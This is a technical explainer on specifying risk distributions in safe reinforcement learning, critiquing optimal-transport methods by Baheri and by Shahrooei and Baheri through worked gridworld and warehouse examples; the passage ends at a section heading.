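# Who decides which states are dangerous: specifying a risk distribution in reinforcement learning, and how it can be wrong or exploited

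## What is a risk distribution over states?

In reinforcement learning, a risk distribution is a probability distribution over the states an agent can be in. A designer specifies it before training, giving more probability to the states that seem safer, and training pushes the agent to divide its time among the states in roughly those proportions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (Baheri, 2023) proposed the method, and *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2024) tried it on a small simulated grid.

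A designer can also tell a learning system what is dangerous by penalising harm, listing forbidden states, or training a second model to recognise danger. Any such rule can be called a "risk assignment". All of them depend on a judgement about danger that somebody made in advance, which can be wrong.

### A robot on three squares

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some state, which is a full description of its situation. It takes an action, the environment moves it to a new state (often with some randomness), and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and this rule may be random. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

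Toy problems of this sort often take place in a gridworld, a floor of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Suppose a cleaning robot works on a row of three squares: left, middle and right. The right square is at the top of a staircase. Most of the dirt collects on that square, so the robot earns its reward there.

The robot tries to maximise its return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of all future rewards. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after r₁ is worth 7.29.

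A fixed policy determines the share of time the robot spends in each square over the long run. Suppose the robot never moves to the left square. From the middle it steps right with probability 0.2, from the right square it steps back with probability 0.6, and otherwise it stays put. In the long run it must step right as often as it steps back, so 0.2m = 0.6r, where m and r are the shares of time it spends in the middle and right squares. The shares add up to 1, so m = 0.75 and r = 0.25. These shares are the policy's stationary distribution. The robot spends a quarter of its time in the right square, at the top of the stairs.

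The starting square doesn't affect that answer, because the robot can always get from either square to the other. But if the right square had a staircase that the robot could fall down and never climb, any policy with a fixed, nonzero chance of falling at each visit to that square would have its entire stationary distribution at the bottom of the stairs.

A close relative, the occupancy measure, counts early visits more heavily than late ones. For a state s and action a it is

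ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the policy's statistical "footprint". If the robot starts in the middle, the right square's share of the footprint is about 0.22 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.11 at γ = 0.5. The behaviour is identical in both cases. A steeper discount just gives more weight to the safe opening steps.

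### The cost of moving probability

Pushing a policy towards a risk distribution requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Baheri uses optimal transport. This is usually pictured as reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The designer chooses the ground cost, c(s, s′), which is the cost of moving one unit of probability from state s to state s′. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each state to each other state, and the optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of any plan that turns one distribution into the other.

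Here are the robot's shares from above beside a target that a cautious designer might prefer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under the policy | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Target share | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Suppose the ground cost is the squared distance in squares, so moving a unit of probability one square costs 1 and moving it two squares costs 4. The left square needs 0.50 more probability. One plan moves 0.50 from the middle to the left and 0.15 from the right to the middle, at a cost of 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. Another moves 0.15 directly from the right to the left, at a cost of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, and the remaining 0.35 from the middle to the left, for a total of 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95. The first plan has the lowest possible cost, so the optimal transport cost is 0.65.

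Baheri uses squared distance, and so do Shahrooei and Baheri, who describe their measure as a Wasserstein distance, the standard name for transport costs built from a distance in this way. But squared distance doesn't account for the stairs. Moving probability from right to middle has the same cost as moving it from middle to left, though only the first move gets the robot away from the drop. If a designer set the cost of the step between middle and right at 10, and the cost of longer trips as the sum of their steps, the same two rows of numbers would give a transport cost of 2.0. Zhu and colleagues call the ground cost "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail". This seems right, because a designer can express, or fail to express, an opinion about danger in the ground cost as well as in the distribution.

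Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common, simpler alternative to transport cost. It compares two distributions state by state, and it can become infinite when one gives some probability to a state and the other gives it none. That would happen immediately here, because the robot never visits the left square. Transport cost is still finite in this case, and it shrinks as the robot's visits shift left.

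### What the distribution means

The target row in the table is a risk distribution. Baheri gives each state a risk value and then forms a distribution over the states, which represents "prior knowledge or preferences regarding the safety of different states". The definition therefore covers both knowledge and preferences, which are different things. In Shahrooei and Baheri's more specific version, domain experts supply the distribution, and safer states get higher probabilities.

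The name "risk distribution" is misleading, because the distribution gives high probability to states the designer considers safe and low probability to dangerous ones, such as the top of the stairs. Zhu and colleagues also use the phrase "safety prior", which is harder to misread.

Shahrooei and Baheri specify a risk distribution for a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles. Every square starts with a safety value of 1 and loses 0.3 for each border or obstacle next to it, except the goal square, which keeps a value of 1. An open square therefore scores 1, a square along one wall 0.7, and a corner 0.4. These values add up to far more than 1, so they must be divided by their total to become probabilities, a step the paper leaves out. On an empty grid of that size, the total would be about 207, giving an open square a probability just under 0.005 and a corner just under 0.002. The open square's low probability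 doesn't mean it is dangerous, since it is the highest on the grid. The probabilities only rank squares against each other, and a larger grid would lower all of them without making any square more dangerous.

A risk distribution covers the states an agent might be in. It is easily confused with the distribution of returns, which distributional reinforcement learning studies. Two policies may both average a return of 5, one reliably and the other by scoring 10 most of the time and occasionally crashing badly. Distributional methods model that spread, and related risk measures focus on its bad tail. Baheri adds to the confusion by referring to "the entire distribution of returns" in the introduction, but the formulas use a distribution over states. Not every method from this group needs a risk distribution. Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, drop it and use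 transport to penalise actions whose estimated values are still shifting.

### Other ways to mark danger

The most popular alternative is a cost function with a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a constrained Markov decision process. Each state-action pair has a cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost, usually discounted, below a threshold. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from essentially the same definition.

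Suppose the cleaning robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends on the right square. Starting from the middle with γ = 0.9, its policy has an expected discounted cost of about 2.2, so it is allowed under a budget of 3 but not under a budget of 2. One advantage of this approach is that the designer doesn't have to say how much cleaning a unit of danger is worth. But the designer does have to put different harms on one scale and choose an acceptable total in discounted units, which hardly anyone has intuitions about.

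A set of unsafe states is cruder and easier to write, because the designer only marks each state as safe or unsafe. The designer must still choose a tolerance, and what it applies to matters a lot. Wachi and colleagues distinguish limiting the expected number of visits to the set from limiting the probability of ever entering it. Over ten steps from the middle square, the robot visits the right square about 2.4 times on average and has an 89% chance of going there at least once. The average is the relevant number if the worry is wear on the wheels, while the probability is relevant if a single visit could mean a fall. The list of unsafe states is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which limit is needed.

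Some dangers are too hard to list in this way, so designers use learned safety models, which replace a written definition with examples. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. "Spilled" is hard to write as a formula over camera pixels, so the researchers trained a classifier on observations labelled safe or unsafe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) formulates the general approach for language model outputs. A learned score between 0 and 1 stands in for a true safety criterion that nobody can evaluate directly, and an output passes if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The designer needs to recognise danger on sight, have examples of enough different kinds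 of it, and pick the threshold.

A risk distribution requires much more specification than these. Every state needs a number, including those where nothing happens, and every pair of states needs a transport cost. On a 15 × 15 grid, that means 225 numbers and 50,625 costs. In practice, these values come from a formula, such as "subtract 0.3 per wall" or "use squared distance", so the expert is judging the formula rather than each value.

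### Judging harm and predicting it

All of these risk assignments mix the question of which outcomes are harmful with the question of which states lead to them. Someone can be very good at recognizing harm but still be poor at judging what causes it.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of a car and a pedestrian to distinguish safety violations from irrecoverable states. A collision is a violation. A car that hasn't yet hit the pedestrian but can no longer stop in time is in an irrecoverable state, because every possible sequence of actions ends in a violation. Thomas, Luo and Ma ask the engineer to list only the violations, because listing the irrecoverable states "would require knowledge of the system dynamics". Their algorithm learns a model of those dynamics and uses it to predict a few steps ahead. This relies on the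 assumption that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps. The assumption is reasonable for a car, since the relevant time is how long the car takes to stop.

Nakamura and colleagues likewise have an expert specify a failure set (sweets already on the table) and compute from it the larger set of states from which failure is certain (bag already yanked too hard). The textbook version of the calculation uses the equation

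V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Here ℓ(s) is a safety margin that is negative inside the failure set, and f(s, a) is the state that follows from taking action a. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the best value the agent can reach one step later. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin along the best available path, and if it is negative, no path avoids failure. For example, suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and ℓ is the gap in metres. At 10 metres per second the car stops within 6.25 metres, so V is 13.75. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so V is negative. A risk assignment based only on position would give both cases the same score.

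Such predictions also depend on what we assume the agent will do next. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines a recoverable set relative to one fixed backup policy, a routine that takes over when a proposed action looks unsafe. If the backup can only brake, the set excludes states where only swerving would prevent a crash.

Safety engineers have for some time separated the question of what counts as a loss from the question of which states could lead to one. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in engineered systems, analysts first identify losses, which "involve something of value to stakeholders", and then look for hazards. The method's handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under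 worst-case conditions in the environment. *E-LENS* (2025) applies the method to AI ethics, where the losses include fairness and reputation. What counts as a loss depends on what people value, but once the losses are fixed, whether a state is a hazard is a factual question.

An agent can have a correct definition of harm and still mispredict whether its actions will cause it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot whose internal model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path and the robot takes it, which could happen even if its rule against collisions were flawless.

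With a cost function or a list of unsafe states, the designer can mark only the harm and let the agent learn which choices lead to it. A risk distribution could be written the same way, by marking down only the states where harm occurs. In Shahrooei and Baheri's grid, however, the reward already includes a penalty of 10 for the harm itself, hitting an obstacle. The risk distribution's deductions of 0.3 are forecasts. They apply to squares beside a wall, where standing does no harm but collisions presumably start. Whether collisions do start there depends on the policy, which the distribution is supposed to shape. If moves always succeed, an agent hits a wall only by steering into it, so for a competent policy the square by the wall is as safe as any other.

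A misspecification is a difference between the risk assignment used in training and the danger it was meant to describe. A gap is a dangerous state that the assignment treats as safe or cannot represent. If each state has only a single number, a designer who finds such an error can't tell from the number whether the mistake was about the harm or about how the state leads to it.

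## How does a risk distribution steer what the agent learns?

A risk distribution enters training as a penalty on the agent's score. Baheri looks for the policy π that maximises

E[G] − λ D(P_π, P_r),

where G is the return, P_π is the policy's stationary distribution, P_r is the risk distribution, and D is the optimal transport cost between them. The positive number λ sets how much a mismatch counts against reward.

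Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the right square, at the top of the stairs. Starting from the middle with γ = 0.9, the policy from the previous section, which we'll call the bold policy, has an expected return of about 2.20 and a transport cost of 0.65 to the cautious target. One timid policy matches the target exactly, spending 0.50 of its time on the left, 0.40 in the middle and 0.10 on the right. Its expected return is about 0.98 and its transport cost is zero, so it scores 0.98 whatever the value of λ. With λ = 1, the bold policy scores higher, at 2.20 − 0.65 = 1.55. With λ = 3, the bold policy scores only 0.25, so the timid policy scores higher. The two scores are equal when λ is about 1.9.

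So λ is an exchange rate between reward and resemblance to the target. It is an awkward one, because the return is discounted and the stationary distribution isn't. If the designer raises γ to 0.99, the robot behaves exactly as before, but the two returns grow to about 24.7 and 10.0 and the switch moves to a λ of about 23. Anyone who tuned λ at one discount factor would have to tune it again at another. (In the proof of Theorem 2, Baheri subtracts λD at every step of the discounted sum instead of once. That version would keep the switch near 0.2 in both cases.)

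Both transport papers pursue this objective with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Its behaviour therefore depends on how the actions in each state rank against each other, and a penalty that leaves the ranking alone can't make the learned policy any safer.

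### The same charge in every square

Baheri's 2023 update replaces the reward r with R(s, a) − λC(s), where C(s) = D(P_π, P_r). The state s doesn't appear on the right-hand side of that definition, so, taken literally, the update subtracts the same λD in every state. Yet the notation C(s) and Baheri's description of it as the transport cost "from state s" both suggest a penalty that depends on the state. Zhu and colleagues remark that C(s) comes "without a specified state-wise decomposition".

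In a task that never ends, a constant penalty of k per step lowers every policy's discounted return by k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). Every entry in the table falls by that amount, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose the robot's moves always succeed. From the middle square, stepping right is worth 9, staying put is worth 8.1 and stepping left is worth 7.29. The best policy is to go right and stay there. This policy is as far from the cautious target as any policy can get, with a transport cost of 2.4. With λ = 1, a penalty of 2.4 per step lowers the three values by 24, to −15, −15.9 and −16.71. Stepping right still comes first by the same margin of 0.9, and it would even with λ = 1000, because the penalty lowers all three values equally.

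A constant charge can still affect training. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that shifting all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Lowering the rewards makes the agent explore more, because the actions it has tried seem worse than the ones it hasn't. Initial Q-values can also greatly affect how fast an agent learns. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a 25 × 25 grid with extra rewards built from the true optimal values, which is about the best guidance possible. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 converged fast, but those that started at 1 or −1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. Baheri's charge could therefore noticeably affect learning, but it would encourage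 the robot to try unfamiliar squares whether or not they were safe.

Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant shift can change the optimal policy if episodes can end, because the agent stops receiving it once the episode is over. Suppose a fall down the stairs ends the episode, and the penalty stays at 2.4 per step. Standing at the top forever is worth (1 − 2.4)/(1 − 0.9) = −14, while jumping immediately is worth −1.4. Unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 12.6 for the fall itself, the robot's best policy is to jump.

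### What a charge for each square would look like

Perhaps Baheri meant C(s) to be state s's share of the transport cost. The obvious split gives each square the cost of moving the probability that leaves it. For the bold policy, the cheapest plan moves 0.50 from the middle square to the left and 0.15 from the right square, at the top of the stairs, to the middle. The middle would then get 0.50 and the top of the stairs only 0.15, mostly because the robot spends more time in the middle. Dividing by the time spent in each square gives 0.67 and 0.60, so the middle still wrongly gets the higher value.

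Each square's charge should measure how the transport cost changes when the robot spends a little more time there. Moving a hundredth of the robot's time from the right square to the middle lowers that cost by 0.01, and so does moving a hundredth from the middle to the left. So if the middle square's charge is 0, the right square's should be 1 and the left square's −1.

| Charge under the bold policy, with λ = 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
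|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transport cost (the 2023 update) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cost of probability leaving the square | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Effect of spending more time there | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the bottom row discourages the robot from standing at the top of the stairs. These numbers also come out of a standard result, which Zhu and colleagues include in their survey. The transport cost equals the largest possible value of

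Σ u(s) P_π(s) + Σ v(s′) P_r(s′), subject to u(s) + v(s′) ≤ c(s, s′) for every pair of states.

The u values, called dual potentials, are the charges. For the robot, u = (−1, 0, 1) and v = (1, 0, −1) give the correct total, 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the general recipe. When an objective depends nonlinearly on the agent's visits, the algorithm takes its derivative at the current policy and uses that as a reward for each state and action. It then improves the policy slightly and recalculates. The steps have to be small because the rewards are only valid near the current policy. If the robot moved to the left square and never left, the same calculation would start to penalize it for staying there.

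This is also why ordinary Q-learning doesn't suit Baheri's objective. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the rewards that follow it. But the transport penalty for an hour in the middle square depends on how the robot spends all its other hours. Milosevic and Scherf note that Q-learning doesn't work on such problems without modification. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) makes the same point about the Bellman equation and presents a method that adjusts the policy directly instead.

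Another obstacle is that Q-learning normally ends up with one preferred action per state, and on three squares such a policy can only stay on one square or alternate between two. Alternating between left and middle comes closest to the cautious target, with a transport cost of 0.10. An exact match requires a policy that acts randomly or remembers where it has been.

The mistake is in the update, and the objective is still workable. Transport cost is convex in the policy's visits, and Milosevic and Scherf explain that researchers can solve such problems by combining reinforcement learning with online optimisation.

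### A bonus for moving with the plan

Shahrooei and Baheri fix part of the problem in their 2024 version. They compute the cheapest transport plan T* from the policy's stationary distribution to the risk distribution. When the agent moves from s to s′, they add

β T*(s, s′) ‖s − s′‖²

to the Q-learning target, where β is a positive weight. They call this quantity a cost, but since they add it, it works as a bonus for moving in the direction the plan moves probability.

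Under the bold policy, the robot receives 0.50β for stepping from the middle to the left, 0.15β for stepping back from the stairs, and nothing for stepping towards them. Unlike the 2023 penalty, this bonus can change the ranking of actions, and here it correctly favours steps away from the stairs.

But the plan often moves probability further than one square, and the agent can only move one square at a time. If the robot has parked at the top of the stairs, the plan moves 0.40 of the robot's time to the middle and 0.50 all the way to the left. The long move accounts for 2.0 of the total cost of 2.4, and the robot can never collect a bonus for it. On a 15 × 15 grid, the plan has 50,625 entries, of which at most 840 connect neighbouring squares. The plan also moves nothing out of squares the current policy never visits, so the agent gets no bonus for leaving them.

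Episodes that end complicate this further. If the agent stays at the goal forever after reaching it, its stationary distribution is entirely on the goal square. The plan then moves probability only out of the goal, so the agent earns no bonus on the way there. For the method to have any effect, the calculation has to treat the agent as returning to the start after each episode, which Shahrooei and Baheri don't discuss.

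The bonus is also never negative, so it doesn't penalize the robot for approaching the stairs. This can be dangerous because the robot has to go to the stairs before it can earn the 0.15β for stepping away. If the bonus were always available, the robot could walk back and forth and collect it every time.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, studied this kind of loop on small grids, some of them with lava. In one setup, they gave the agent a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for stepping away. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares would earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with this bonus, the agent never learned the task.

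Shahrooei and Baheri avoid the loop by setting a transition's bonus to zero for the rest of the episode once the agent has used it. They compute a new plan when the episode ends. The robot can still earn a bonus for visiting the stairs, but only once per episode.

Potential-based reward shaping is the usual way to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Müller and Kudenko explain that this is the only form of extra reward guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged when nothing is known about the environment.

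The transport bonus doesn't have this form. A robot that stays put gets no bonus, whereas potential-based shaping would give it (γ − 1)Φ(s). The two agree only if Φ is zero everywhere, which would make every other bonus zero too. The method therefore isn't guaranteed to keep the original optimal policy. A safety method is supposed to change which policy is best, so this isn't an objection in itself. But Shahrooei and Baheri also don't prove that their update finds the intended new policy, the one that maximises expected return minus the transport penalty.

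### What the theorems prove

In Theorem 1, Baheri claims that the policy with the lowest transport cost to the risk distribution is "safer", meaning that its state distribution is closer to the risk distribution. Transport cost is also the measure of closeness, so the claim is true by definition for any risk distribution, including a badly specified one.

Suppose someone enters the robot's target backwards, with 0.10 on the left and 0.50 at the top of the stairs. The bold policy then has a transport cost of 0.35 and the timid policy 0.80, so the bold policy counts as "safer". Baheri concludes from the theorem that minimising transport cost moves the policy towards safer behaviour, but that follows only if the risk distribution is right, which the theorem can't show.

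Theorem 2 shows that the best achievable score with the transport penalty is never higher than the best achievable score without it. This is correct, but it holds for any non-negative penalty, including one made of random numbers. For the 2024 update the inequality is reversed, since adding a non-negative bonus can't lower the best score.

Theorem 3 is more useful. It describes what happens when the designer increases λ. Let π₁ be an optimal policy for λ₁ and π₂ an optimal policy for a smaller value λ₂, with transport costs D₁ and D₂. Baheri claims that D₁ ≤ D₂, so increasing λ never moves the optimal policy further from the risk distribution.

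The printed proof doesn't quite get there. Baheri assumes that D₁ > D₂ and tries to derive a contradiction, but a factor of λ₂/λ₁ disappears from one side of an inequality without explanation. The last line is then that π₁ does at least as well as π₂ under λ₂. This doesn't contradict the optimality of π₂, because two policies can tie. It is possible to repair the argument, but there is a shorter proof. Each policy is optimal for its own λ, so

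R₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁D₂

R₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂D₁.

Adding these makes the returns cancel and leaves

(λ₁ − λ₂)(D₂ − D₁) ≥ 0.

Since λ₁ is larger than λ₂, D₂ is at least as large as D₁, which proves the theorem. The second inequality then gives R₂ ≥ R₁, so the extra closeness never comes with a higher return.

The theorem applies to policies that actually maximise the objective, which the 2023 update has no way of finding. It also treats the risk distribution as given. With the cautious target, a large enough λ would limit the robot to about a tenth of its time at the top of the stairs. With the backwards target, the same λ would have it spend about half its time there. (Baheri's fourth theorem is about how often the agent visits states near the risk distribution, which is a separate question.)

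### The gridworld experiment

Baheri's 2023 paper has no experiments, and Baheri calls for them in the discussion. Shahrooei and Baheri tested the 2024 update on a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles, where the agent could move up, down, left or right. The reward was −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and +10 for reaching the goal. They used the risk distribution from the previous section, which gives lower values to squares beside borders and obstacles. They compared their method with standard Q-learning over 500 episodes and five random seeds.

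Shahrooei and Baheri's agent hit obstacles 30% less often on average, converged about 150 episodes sooner, and reached short episodes more quickly. Its return was also higher, but the return includes the transport bonus, and they attribute the higher return to the bonus never being negative. The return is therefore weak evidence that the agent did better at the original task. Collision rate and episode length don't include the bonus, and both improved, so the agent probably did learn the task faster.

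It is much less clear that the risk distribution caused the drop in collisions. Both agents lost 10 points for every collision, so standard Q-learning would have learned to avoid obstacles anyway. The collision count covered all of training, including the early episodes, when an agent has learned little. An agent that converges 150 episodes sooner has fewer of these episodes, so faster learning may explain most of the drop.

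The bonus might also have reduced collisions for a reason unrelated to where the obstacles were. In many gridworlds, an agent that hits an obstacle stays where it is. If that was true here, a collision could never earn a bonus, because the distance moved was zero, while a successful move sometimes could. A uniform target might have reduced collisions by a similar amount.

The target was fairly close to uniform. A square along one wall had 70% of an open square's probability, and the goal had no more than any other open square, which would be just under 0.005 on an empty grid. An agent that reaches the goal once per episode and then starts again would need episodes of about 200 steps to match that probability, but crossing the empty grid from corner to corner takes only 28 steps.

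The shorter episodes therefore probably took the agent further from the safety distribution, although Shahrooei and Baheri interpret them as a sign that the policy is aligning with it. An agent that heads straight for the goal visits a narrow strip of squares, while the distribution is spread over the whole grid. The paper doesn't report the transport cost of the learned policies, which would show which interpretation is right.

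The choice of distance may also matter. Squared straight-line distance treats two squares on opposite sides of a wall as close. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiments suggest this could be a problem, although they used potential-based shaping rather than transport. Their agents learned faster than unguided agents when guided by the shortest walkable path to the goal, but not when guided by straight-line distance.

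Straight-line guidance also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, even though it left the optimal policy essentially unchanged. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses cancelled out over a whole episode, but they could still mislead an agent that had only just started learning. Guidance that works well for the final policy can evidently still do harm during training, which is when Shahrooei and Baheri counted collisions.

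Shahrooei and Baheri tested only one risk distribution, which they wrote knowing where the obstacles were. Testing a uniform distribution and a wrong one would have shown whether the safety values contributed anything and how much damage a mistake in the distribution does. They also used only five seeds, which is few for an algorithm with this much randomness.

They acknowledge that their main limitation is the need for an accurate risk distribution, which can be hard to define in a complex environment. They also list the computation needed to find a new transport plan after every episode as a limitation. Zhu and colleagues give a running time for exact solvers that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of states. Doubling the width and height of the grid quadruples the number of states, so it would multiply the running time by more than 64.

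Zhu and colleagues say the 2024 method improves safety in practice on small tasks, but they warn that a poor safety prior "can push learning in the wrong direction". The backwards target shows how easily this could happen. Under the bold policy, the optimal plan would move 0.25 from the middle to the right and 0.10 from the middle to the left, so the robot would get two and a half times as much reward for stepping towards the stairs as for stepping away from them.

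## Does matching the risk distribution keep the agent out of danger?

Asking an agent to match a risk distribution can itself reward the agent for entering dangerous states, even if the designer knows exactly which states are dangerous and specifies the distribution correctly.

### Three cells

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with three cells in a row, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The two end cells are safe, and the middle cell is a lane where forklifts drive. The designer splits the probability equally between the safe cells, so the risk distribution is (1/2, 0, 1/2).

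A robot that parks at cell 0 is never in danger. But matching the target means moving half of its probability to cell 2, at a squared distance of 4, so its transport cost is 2. For a robot that parks in the forklift lane at cell 1, half of the probability moves one cell left and half moves one cell right, so its transport cost is 1 and it counts as safer by this measure.

Another robot wanders between the two ends. From either end it steps into the lane with probability 0.1, and from the lane it steps to each end with probability 0.5. In the long run it must enter the lane as often as it leaves, so 0.1(1 − m) = m, where m is its share of time in the lane. That gives m = 1/11, with 5/11 at each end. Only the 1/11 of probability mass in the lane has to move, and it moves one cell, so the transport cost is 1/11.

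| Behaviour | Share of time in cells 0, 1, 2 | Cost with squared distance | Cost with plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks at a safe end | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Parks in the lane | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanders across the lane | 5/11, 1/11, 5/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

With plain distance, the lane no longer scores better than a safe end, but wandering still scores best by a wide margin. The only robot that never meets a forklift has the worst score in the table or ties for the worst.

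Crossing less often improves the match further. A robot that leaves an end with probability q at each step spends a fraction q/(1 + q) of its time in the lane, and this fraction is also its transport cost. The transport cost falls towards zero as crossings become rarer, but jumps to 2 (or 1, with plain distance) if the robot stops crossing.

This means that no finite penalty for entering the lane can fix the problem. Take Baheri's objective with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and charge the robot 1,000 for every step in the lane. A robot that leaves an end with probability 0.0001 has an expected discounted charge of about 0.9 and almost no transport cost, so it scores about −0.9. The parked robot scores −2. If the designer raises the charge, the robot can do better than parking by crossing even less often. (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the target would at least forbid this, because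 it would be infinite.)

The 2024 update happens to hide some of this, because a robot parked at cell 0 can't receive a bonus for the plan's long move to cell 2. So the update doesn't reward the robot for entering the lane, although it does reward a wandering robot for leaving it.

### Safety doesn't require coverage

The parked robot does badly because a target distribution assigns each place a share of the agent's time, with the shares adding up to 1, while safety only requires the agent to stay out of certain places. To match a target of (1/2, 0, 1/2), the robot has to use both safe cells, and it can only get from one to the other through the lane.

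The designer could instead give cell 0 all the probability, but no single target can express that either end is fine. With this target, a robot parked at cell 0 would have a transport cost of zero, while one parked at the other safe end would have a cost of 4, compared with 1 for a robot in the lane.

The same demand appears in Shahrooei and Baheri's gridworld, where the goal gets no more probability than any open square. Suppose the goal were in a corner of an empty 15 × 15 grid. An agent that reached it and stayed would have a transport cost of about 132, close to the highest possible. An agent that stood in the centre and never reached the goal would have a cost of about 35. Shahrooei and Baheri also don't specify what value an obstacle square gets. Read literally, their rule treats an obstacle surrounded by open floor as perfectly safe.

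### Why Theorem 4 fails

In the fourth theorem, Baheri claims that the policy with the lowest transport cost also maximises the expected number of visits to states close to the risk distribution. A state is close if the transport cost between it and the risk distribution is at most some number δ. Baheri never defines the distribution that represents a single state, but the natural reading is that it puts all the probability on that state.

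With squared distance, the ends of the warehouse have a cost of 2 and the forklift lane has a cost of 1. If δ = 1, only the forklift lane is close to the risk distribution. By the theorem, the policy that best matches the designer's safety preferences is the one that spends the most time in that lane.

The theorem is false. A counterexample needs a policy that minimises the transport cost, and no such policy exists if the robot can always make its crossings rarer. So suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot slides off an end with probability at least 0.1 per step whatever it does. It must then spend at least 1/11 of its time in the lane, and moving that share out gives a transport cost of at least 1/11. The wandering robot spends exactly 1/11 of its time there and has a transport cost of exactly 1/11, the lowest possible. But a robot that stays in the lane spends 11 times as much time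 there as the wandering robot does.

Baheri's proof relies on a "contraction property", meaning that an agent's visits over any finite period are at least as close to the risk distribution as its long-run shares. The wandering robot is a counterexample. If it starts at cell 0, its visits after one step are all at cell 0, which gives a cost of 2, while its long-run cost is 1/11. Baheri derives the property from the triangle inequality, which squared distance doesn't satisfy. Moving probability directly from 0 to 2 has a cost of 4, but moving it one cell at a time has a total cost of only 2. Baheri then states the conclusion about visits without deriving it.

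The underlying mistake is to expect a single state to resemble a spread-out distribution. With squared distance, a state's distance from the target is the target's variance plus the squared distance from that state to the target's mean. The "closest" state is therefore the one nearest the middle of the safe region, even if that region is a path around a pond and its middle is in the water. With plain distance and δ = 1, all three warehouse cells count as close, so every policy visits only close states and the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

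### The ground cost is a second specification

A high transport cost on the dangerous step helped in the staircase example, but it doesn't help here. Suppose each move into or out of the lane has a cost of 10, and the cost of a longer trip is the sum of the costs of its steps. The robot parked at a safe end and the robot parked in the lane then both have a total cost of 10, while the wandering robot has a total cost of 10/11. The robot parked at a safe end never enters the lane, but its cost includes moving probability through the lane in the transport plan.

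It is better to set a separate penalty for moving probability between the two safe cells. Call this penalty e, and let k be the penalty for moving probability out of the lane. The parked robot's total penalty is e/2, and the wandering robot's is kq/(1 + q). Since q can be arbitrarily small, parking always has the lower total penalty only if e = 0.

With e = 0, the transport cost is k times the share of time spent in the lane. The ground cost can therefore fix the example, but only by reducing the method to an ordinary cost function on an unsafe set, which the designer could have written without specifying a target distribution.

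In the warehouse, the usual ground costs ranked the robots wrongly even though the target was correct. An expert who checks the safety values but accepts squared distance as the default ground cost has reviewed only part of the specification.

### What an average leaves out

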